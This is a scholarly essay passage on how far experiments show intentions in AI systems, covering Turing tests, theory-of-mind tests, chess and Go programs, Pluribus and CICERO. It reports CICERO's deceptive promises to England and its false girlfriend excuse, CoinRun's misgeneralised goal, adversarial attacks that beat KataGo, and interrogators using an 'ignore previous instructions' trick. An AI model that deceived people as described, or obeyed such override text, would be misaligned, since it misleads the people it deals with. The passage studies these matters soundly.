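Sometimes people see less intention than the words would normally suggest. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, a person says that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" Half the participants thought that a person had written such replies, and half thought that an AI companion had. The second group took the replies as irony less often and had weaker brain responses to the ironic remarks, although both groups read the same lines, which the experimenters had prepared in advance. It may be reasonable to expect more misunderstandings from an AI, but then the judgment mostly reflects what the reader already thought about AI. By contrast, the 327 participants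 in a study by Petrasch and Jucks (2026), *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, wrongly expected ChatGPT to notice sarcasm.

An observer can also be right that a conversation has a purpose but wrong about whose purpose it is. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot named Day, gave it a hidden goal for each conversation, and had 22 adults chat with it over a month. When Day kept asking about their feelings, some felt pushed, and one woman said it had a mind of its own. The conversations were indeed being steered, but toward goals the researchers had chosen and written into Day's instructions. When the researchers revealed this, some participants felt they could now see what was controlling Day.

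An impression is evidence of intention only if people have it more often when an intention is present than when it is absent. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(impression | intention) / P(impression | no intention)

In Heider and Simmel's film, 33 of 34 students described lifeless shapes as living things, a false-positive rate of about 0.97. Even if observers never missed a real intention, they would be only 1.03 times as likely to report one when it was present as when it was absent, so their reports would be almost no evidence. The film is an extreme case because its makers arranged the shapes to move as if they had purposes. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that companies now deliberately design chatbots to seem human, so an untrained observer's impression of a chatbot may be only slightly stronger evidence.

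### The imitation game

Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, uses a contest instead of casual impressions to judge a machine. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later writers often say that a machine passes if interrogators are right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing gave that figure only as a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

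Most researchers now use a version of the Turing test in which a person and a machine both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Some of the language models had only a short prompt, which gave some background and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games. The table gives the share of games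 in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| System | Prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o | Short | 17% | 25% | – |
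| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human less than half the time, the rate expected from guessing, so they could clearly recognise a weak machine. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they did worse than guessing. Models had improved quickly since *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier and easier test by the same two researchers in which each interrogator spoke to only one partner. GPT-4's success rate in that test ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on its prompt, while ELIZA's was 22 per cent, higher than that of any version of GPT-3.5.

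Winning this game does not show whether a machine intends to deceive the interrogator, partly because interrogators were not looking for intentions. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and the reasons they gave afterwards were most often about writing style. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that a witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a human, or by not matching their idea of an AI. This has little to do with intentions. The people who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona intended to convince the interrogator, but they lost almost three games in four. A chatbot that says it is an AI will lose at once, whatever else it intends.

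The prompts offer better evidence about goals. The short prompt gave the model a goal and left it to find the means, while the persona prompt also supplied means such as slang and shyness. If GPT-4.5 had been good at choosing means to this goal, it might have adopted slang and shyness without being told to, but it won only 36 per cent of its games with the short prompt, against 73 per cent with the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The 73 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of goal-directed rationality than it looks, because people had chosen some of the means.

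A newer model did that part itself. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that human players received and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a convincing imitator. They added only a rule about the length of answers. They then ran the game in Finnish, expecting the model to do badly because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. Their measure of the judges' success was

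(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if they do no better than chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, a score of 0.03. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the judges could tell. Colloquial Finnish misled them most: they treated forms like "gonna" as human, and when they went by language they were wrong more often than right. The model had evidently found suitable means to the goal. It may have worked them out, or it may have learned them from the many published descriptions of earlier Turing tests.

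Judges can also miss evidence that is there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked which was which. They measured success with d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. For GPT-4's answers, people scored 1.36 when asked to find the AI and 1.10 when asked to find the human. For GPT-5's, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. Yet GPT-5 scored about 2 when it did the judging, and a simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5 per cent of the time. By this measure, GPT-5's answers could still be distinguished from people's, though people had trouble doing so. But punctuation and typing errors have nothing to do with intentions, so failing the test because of them would be no more informative about a machine's intentions than passing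 it.

Even longer games with sharper judges would not show whether a model intends to convince the interrogator. Suppose a person with that aim would make a joke at a certain point. A model with the same aim would make the joke, but so would a model without it that had learned what such a person would write. Their transcripts would be identical, so an observer could distinguish the models only in a situation where they would behave differently. If no such situation existed, an interpretationist would say that the models did not differ in their aims.

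### Reading other minds

Zhao and colleagues took their written answers from a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In the best-known tests of this ability, a character in a story comes to believe something false, and the test-taker, who knows the truth, has to say what the character thinks or will do. Young children tend to answer as if the character also knew the truth.

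In one story that the psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote to test language models, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag ("popcorn") and another about what Sam believes is in it ("chocolate"). A model that just repeated the most prominent word in the story would get at least one wrong.

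In early 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved most tasks of this kind. Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories that should have made them easier. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. In another, Sam cannot read the label, and GPT-3.5 again gave the wrong answer. It seemed to have learned how this kind of story usually ends instead of keeping track of what Sam could know.

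The version Kosinski published in 2024 took account of this. It used forty new tasks, each with eight scenarios. Some scenarios gave the character a true belief, for instance because she had opened the container, and others swapped the contents and the label. A model received credit for a task only if it got all eight scenarios right. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children.

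The same year, Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly at recognising social blunders. In one story, Lisa calls some curtains horrible without realising that her friend has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it nearly always chose correctly. Apparently it had made the inference but was too cautious to state it. LLaMA2 beat people on the original question, but only because it tended to answer that characters did not know things, whatever the story implied.

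These are old models. Zhao and colleagues found that by the time of GPT-5, readers had trouble telling a model's explanations of characters' lies, jokes and misunderstandings from those of people. Recent disputes are more about what the tests measure. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many evaluations confuse predicting words with understanding minds. The paper adds that even a standard test for people, in which they read emotions from photographs of eyes, may not measure how they attribute mental states. Models may also state what someone believes but fail to use it. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with short stories. In one, Mary picks up a sealed tube of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. Models usually said correctly that Mary did not know about the mould, but were much worse at predicting that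 she would pay for the crisps.

Even perfect scores on theory-of-mind tests would not show that a model had aims of its own. A football commentator can say what each team is trying to do without caring who wins. In a false-belief task, the model answers a question about what a character believes, and neither answer gets the model anything it might want. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) also finds that a model's skill at theory of mind does not necessarily go with a tendency to attribute a mind to itself, as measured by its self-ratings on questions such as whether it has desire-like states that explain its actions.

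To deceive someone is to try to make her believe something false, so a system that cannot represent false beliefs cannot intend to deceive in the full sense. Some intentions therefore require theory of mind. Failing a theory-of-mind test can be more informative than passing one, because failure is evidence that a model lacks these intentions, while a good score only removes one reason for denying that it has them.

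### When the test is in the training data

Psychologists designed most of these tests for children and animals. A language model, unlike them, may have been trained on the tests, papers about them and many novels in which people explain their motives. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have described the resulting difficulty for tests of sentience as a "gaming problem", because a model trained on human text can reproduce the signs that testers look for whether or not it has what those signs normally indicate. Jones and Bergen saw a small example of this when questions about human experience, such as what it is like to be in love, were among the least effective ways to identify the machine, probably because people have written so much about such things.

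The simplest way to guard against memorised answers is to write new test items, as Kosinski did, or to alter old ones, as Ullman did. A model could still answer these from a more general knowledge of how people talk about minds. Once the items are published, later models may train on them, so later tests need new ones.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a stricter test for machine consciousness, in which researchers keep a system away from human writing about consciousness and see whether it comes up with the ideas by itself. This approach seems unlikely to work for intentions. Developers might remove passages about consciousness from the training data and still have a useful model. But people wrote almost every sentence in the data for some purpose, so removing everything that shows signs of purpose would leave almost nothing.

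Interrogators can also try inputs unlike ordinary human text. The most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this and those who did may simply have been better judges. Such tricks help identify a language model but do not show whether it wants anything.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of intentionality. As a general rule this is too strong, because behaviour is also the main evidence that other people have intentions. Language models are a harder case because learning from human text could also explain much of their behaviour. *Interrogating artificial agency* concludes that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering its architecture as well as its behaviour. Researchers can also study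 programs that were never trained on human behaviour, such as those that learn games by playing against themselves.

### Meaning something by it

Conversation might still provide evidence of a special kind, because on one influential account nobody can mean anything without an intention. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends three things:

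1. that the utterance should produce some response in an audience, such as a belief,
2. that the audience should recognise this intention, and
3. that the audience should respond at least partly because they recognise it.

Grice explained the third condition with the example of a man who wants Mr X to know that Mrs X is having an affair. Showing Mr X a photograph of her with her lover would not count as communication in Grice's sense, because Mr X would reach his own conclusion whatever he thought the man intended. Drawing a picture of them would count, because Mr X would learn nothing from it unless he realised that the man was trying to tell him something.

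This standard is demanding because the speaker needs an intention about what someone else will think about her intentions, which requires theory of mind. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that her train leaves from platform 4. She believes it partly because she assumes that the chatbot is trying to inform her, which is all that Grice requires of an audience. But she would do the same if the chatbot had no intentions, so her understanding is not evidence that it meant anything.

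Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a similar idea in 2020 to argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions that people use them to convey, and text contains only the expressions. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the statistical patterns well enough to predict what one of the islanders, B, would reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

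The octopus story has not held up as a prediction about performance. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written so much about them, and many models now process images. Bender and Koller could answer that good advice still does not amount to understanding. The octopus clearly has intentions, because it cuts the cable out of loneliness and pretends to be B. But it does not grasp what the words are about, so the example concerns intentionality more than intention.

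Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the same fact, that models see only text, and draws a more hopeful conclusion. A writer has beliefs B and desires D. From these she forms a communicative intention I, and from the intention comes an utterance U:

B, D → I → U

A language model trains only on text, but the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions help to predict that text. If a document begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a good model has to continue it as someone who believes the claim would. Andreas argues that models therefore sometimes form rough representations of these mental states, and that the representations affect what the models write next in the way the writer's own states would.

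Andreas illustrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both, even where the sets conflict. Each article has a single author, whom nothing in the text identifies. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state halfway through an article 98 per cent of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of the articles it produced matched that type's beliefs. Radford and colleagues found a similar effect with real text in 2017, when they trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data did not include star ratings. They could make the network write praise or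 complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent and use features of an author, but weaker evidence about intention. A unit that tracks favourable reviews could be tracking the tone of the text rather than anyone's intention to express a view. Representing an author's intention is also different from having one. Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent with communicative intentions, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. It begins with no commitment to any author. If it happens to write "sentient" after "rutabagas are", it then continues in line with a view it did not hold before. Modern chatbots are a harder case, because their later training encourages them to write as the same assistant every time.

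In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald considered the opposite view, that a language model is like a library or a photocopier and only passes on meanings that people have put into texts. New sentences fit this view, because the model builds them from words that already have meanings. New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose a woman describes her new boat to a chatbot and asks it for a name. It suggests "Marrowby" and adds that Marrowby will need a deep mooring. Nobody had used that word for the boat before, so if it refers to the boat in the second remark, it cannot have inherited its reference from the training data. When a person coins a name, the usual explanation is that she intends to use it for a certain thing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have such intentions too, and regard new names as limited evidence for this, particularly for those who already accept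 interpretationism.

One reply is that the woman's own intentions are enough to settle what the name refers to, because she asked for a name for her boat. If she had drawn letters from a bag instead, the result would name the boat just as well, even though a bag has no intentions. This reply works less well when a language agent invents a name for a file or procedure that no user has asked about and keeps using the name for hours.

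*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions needed for ChatGPT's names to refer are those of its designers. Its author imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account. If their bank's computer sent a message to "SAMUEL", the name would refer to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The general intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers would be enough to settle which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature can be right or wrong because someone designed it to show the true temperature. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so its sentences can be true even if it intends nothing. The essay rejects Steffen Koch's view that a model inherits the reference of names directly from the people whose posts it trained on, as a child picks up a name from her parents,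 because training treats those posts only as data about sequences of words.

The same explanation applies to the name "Marrowby". Developers designed the chatbot to supply names on request, so the name can refer to the boat without the chatbot intending it to. This weakens Lederman and Mahowald's inference, but it does not show that the chatbot lacks intentions. Pupils still mean what they say even if their school designed its lessons to make them truthful. The designers' intentions also explain very little about why the chatbot chose that name or recommended one mooring over another. Any purpose of the chatbot's own would have to show in choices like these.

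## Evidence from games: board games, poker, Diplomacy and repeated dilemmas

Choices are easier to interpret in a game than in a conversation because the rules define winning. An observer can assume that a chess program is trying to reach checkmate, predict its moves, and count how many predictions are right. Games also quickly produce situations nobody has met before. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected about 530 million chess positions from 10 million online games. Only 14.7 per cent of the positions in new games from a later month were already in the collection, and most of those came from the first few moves, so a program that plays the rest of the game well cannot be retrieving stored moves.

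A program can win without winning being its goal. Designers choose the reward, but training may instil something that merely goes along with it. In the video game CoinRun, a program rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. Even a real goal can be hard to identify precisely. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system. With a program, one can at least look up what training rewarded. The chess program AlphaZero received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, however long the game took, so a preference for quick wins, if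 it had one, would need some other explanation.

### How AlphaZero looks ahead

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value, its estimate of the final result. Before each move, AlphaZero plays out imagined continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions in earlier continuations, or that it has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this in the average for each move that led there. AlphaZero then chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

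Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 5 per cent. The search tries it a few times and finds that the positions a few moves later are excellent. It goes back to the sacrifice more and more, until 80 per cent of the continuations begin with it, and AlphaZero gives up its queen. After the game, training changes the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

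In this formula, z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the share of the search that went to it and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. A further term keeps the network's weights small. In the example, training pushes the sacrifice's probability up from 5 per cent towards 80. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will suggest the sacrifice straight away.

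In a 100-game match with a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Because AlphaZero works out where its moves lead before it chooses one, it meets the stronger of Butlin's two standards, action for reasons. But playing this well does not by itself show that a program is planning.

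### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues showed that the inference fails. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in their collection of positions, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. They then trained a network to predict these estimates. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6 per cent).

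Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The table gives Elo ratings, where a player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about ten times as much in their games.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
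| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | – |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's rating and 566 to Leela's. But Leela without search is still within 200 points of AlphaZero with search, and an observer who saw only the ratings could not tell which program was looking ahead. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates is close to the copy that Butlin described, because Stockfish did the planning and the network learned to predict the results well enough to use them in new positions.

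Researchers disagree about how strong such networks are. Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which they call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the ratings may differ because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, because programs punish small mistakes more severely, or because the two groups' ratings are not comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master", noting that online ratings run well above ratings from face-to-face play and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments. Developers have since improved the networks. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one that learned from Leela Chess Zero and strengthened Leela when the developers put it back into the full program.

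Puzzle-solving is an especially poor guide to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Chessformer network on puzzles alone. It improved more at solving puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 points.

How Ruoss and colleagues' networks finish games is more revealing than their ratings. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. It was trained on Stockfish's estimates, which gave every forced mate a 100 per cent chance of winning, so its training did not favour the shorter one. Its input is also limited to the current position, with no record of its earlier moves, so it can start on one winning plan, switch to another, and sometimes let the opponent draw. In Bratman's terms, it has not settled on a plan. A player who intended to finish with her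 knight would keep to that plan unless a better one turned up. The network may look ahead internally to some extent, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override lookahead in a Leela network.

Chess networks can also be tested on unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy Stockfish's moves after removing certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those with three white queens. In puzzles that included such positions, 99.6 per cent of its moves were legal and it solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to fifteen knights, 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal, but it found Stockfish's preferred move only 2 per cent of the time. Its knowledge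 of the rules evidently generalised better than its ability to choose strong moves.

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. The shuffle makes memorised openings useless but doesn't change the goal, so a player that worked out its moves from the goal should play almost as well. The network's lower placing suggests that it relied partly on familiar patterns. Against opponents on the website Lichess, many of them human, its rating hardly changed between the two games. The researchers suggest that this is because people also depend on memorised openings.

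A third variant, Horde, changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The network came last, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. These wins are weak evidence that it adopted the new goal, because capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde at all, since it aims at checkmate and White has no king, which shows that a program can plan very well towards a goal its programmers fixed and still be unable to switch to another.

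### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, a free program trained by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves.

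Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. They then blocked this tactic with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, which is more than enough to beat the best professionals. Yet this adversary loses to amateurs.

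Searching more positions helps KataGo resist the attack, but only slowly. At ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. People can use the same strategy. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

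KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before. A plausible explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This works on a branching group, but around a ring it can count the same liberties repeatedly, so the group looks safe when it is nearly dead. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that self-play would hardly ever have corrected the mistake.

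KataGo could have been trying to win even though it misjudged the position. If it believes that the ring is safe, it makes sense to ignore the threat and play elsewhere. The defeats are therefore better evidence about KataGo's beliefs than about its goals. They also show how much a claim about rationality can depend on the opponent, since enthusiasts and professionals had not found this weakness in years of games.

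KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The new versions hardly ever lost to the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against one of the new versions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued into 2024. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The second repair alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary but, when searching 512 positions a move, lost 81 per cent of games to a new one. The third was a Go program built on a vision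 transformer, a kind of network that does not depend on passing information between neighbouring points. A ring attack beat that as well, so the network's design cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn what a different opponent could do.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In 24 prepared openings, each containing a ring, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. However, KataGo's later versions had also resisted the original adversary, only to lose to a newly trained one.

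Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that is harder to explain as a reasonable mistake. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, although a rule against repeating positions forbids the capture. KataGo's input includes which moves that rule forbids, and the exchange would not help it even without the rule. No obvious false belief would make giving up the stones sensible, so the move looks more like a habit from training that the adversary has learned to trigger.

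### Why Pluribus bluffs

Poker players can mislead each other because their cards are hidden, unlike the pieces in chess and Go. The poker program Pluribus bluffs often and well, and it learned to do so without examples of human play. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won about five big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

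A simplified final bet between two players shows where the bluffs come from. The pot holds $100, and the first player bets another $100. She has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Her opponent can fold and lose nothing more, or he can pay $100 to see her cards. If she is bluffing he gains $200, which is the pot plus her bet. If she is not, he loses his $100. When a share p of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

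200p − 100(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 1/3, so he needs to win one time in three to break even. If she bluffs less often than that, he should always fold. If half her bets are bluffs, he gains $50 on average by calling every time. She does best to make exactly one bet in three a bluff, since then he can't gain by changing what he does. The right share depends on the size of the bet, and for a bet of half the pot it is one in four.

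Suppose she gets 20 unbeatable hands in this situation over an evening. If she never bluffs, he folds every time and she collects 20 pots, or $2,000. If she adds 10 bluffs, each of her 30 bets earns $100 on average whether he calls or folds, so she makes $3,000.

Pluribus's training tends to reach this balance through the running totals of regret. Early on, the program's copies call at random, so betting with a weak hand loses money. As they learn to fold against bets, which now usually mean strength, the training procedure calculates that betting with weak hands would have earned more and makes such bets more likely. Bluffs become common, the copies learn to call again, and bluffing earns less. Real hands are much more complicated, with six players, several rounds of betting and weak cards that may improve, but the same pressures apply.

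Everyday bluffs are attempts to deceive, but Pluribus's do not need to be. The opponent in the example could know the player's exact strategy, including that one bet in three is a bluff, and still have no good reply. He would be uncertain about her cards without believing anything false. If he calls half the time, as he should, she wins $100 on half of her bluffs and loses $100 on the other half, so on average she does no better than if she had given up those hands. Her bluffs make money only because they lead him to call when she is strong.

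Pluribus tracks something like its opponents' beliefs. As a hand goes on, it calculates how likely each possible holding would seem to an observer who saw only the betting and knew everyone's strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that sees a rival walk away from some cheese and cannot tell whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. A poker player who bets on bad cards might likewise have misjudged them. Misjudgment can't explain Pluribus's bluffs, because the program calculates these probabilities and plans its bets for strong and weak hands together.

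Human professionals also study balanced strategies, and it would be odd to deny that they mean to bluff. They usually want the opponent to fold, and Pluribus could be said to want the same when it searches for its best play. But a professional who wanted to deceive a particular opponent would bluff more if that opponent folded too often and less if the opponent always called, and Pluribus does not adjust in this way. The evidence that Pluribus aims to win chips is therefore stronger than the evidence that it intends to deceive.

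### CICERO's plans and promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. No player can win quickly alone, and promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes CICERO, a program that a team at Meta built to play the game. Unlike ChatGPT, CICERO chooses its strategy outside the language model.

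CICERO first predicts what every player is likely to do, given the board and their conversations. It then looks for better moves without straying too far from what a person might do. In simplified form, it chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability of the action according to a model trained on human games, Q(a) is how well CICERO expects to do after it, and λ controls how closely CICERO sticks to human habits. Suppose that people in England's position support France 80 per cent of the time and attack it 20 per cent of the time, but Q is 0.1 higher for attacking. With λ = 0.1, the probability of attack rises to about 40 per cent. With λ = 0.02, the expected gain has much more influence, and the probability rises to about 97 per cent. CICERO predicts the other players' moves in the same way, since its own best move depends on theirs.

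CICERO uses this calculation to choose a planned move for itself and a move for the player it is writing to, which the developers call "intents". The language model then writes a message that fits these intents, such as an offer to support an army into Burgundy. The developers trained it to do this on messages from human games, which they had labelled with the moves the players seemed to have in mind. Other parts of the program discard messages that are nonsensical, conflict with the intents or would give away too much. CICERO recalculates as the conversation goes on, so a reply can change its plan.

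In 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

The intents resemble intentions in that they represent moves CICERO has yet to make and affect both what it writes and what it does. For a representationalist, they are a very clear case of an internal state with a causal role. But CICERO drops a plan whenever a new calculation favours another, so it lacks the resistance to reconsidering that Bratman attributes to intentions. It would break an agreement with an ally as readily as it would change an unannounced move, unless it expected the ally's reaction to harm its position.

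Meta's team described CICERO as largely honest because its messages reflect what it plans when it sends them. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in *AI deception* (2024). In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the same waters, and told Germany that England trusted it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

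Whether the attack was premeditated depends on what CICERO planned when it wrote to England. If it planned to help England and changed its mind later, it was unreliable but not lying. If it already planned to attack, then the safeguards had failed and the language model had written something that did not fit the intents. We could only guess at a human diplomat's plans, but CICERO computes its plans explicitly, so we could tell from a log of them which it was. Even if all its messages were accurate, CICERO could still mislead people by keeping quiet, since one of its filters is meant to stop it from revealing planned attacks to their victims.

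Park and colleagues also cite an exchange that took place after CICERO had been down for ten minutes. A player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The answer was false, but CICERO's planning system had not planned it. The language model had probably produced the kind of excuse that people give in online games.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) examines how much CICERO's success depends on communication. The study covers two dozen games between people and CICERO, with more than 200 hours of human play. The researchers converted messages into a formal notation that let them separate proposals about moves from other conversation. CICERO consistently outplayed people, but its communication with them was limited, and it had difficulty with both persuasion and deception. The researchers conclude that it wins mainly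 through strategy. This makes its victories weaker evidence that it chooses words for their effect on other people. The findings also count against describing CICERO as a master manipulator, though it may still have been trying to deceive people when it failed.

### Language models in repeated games

CICERO's developers gave it a planner, but researchers have also tested chatbots without a separate planner on simple economic games, giving them only a description of the rules. The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn a player more overall because it affects what the other player does next.

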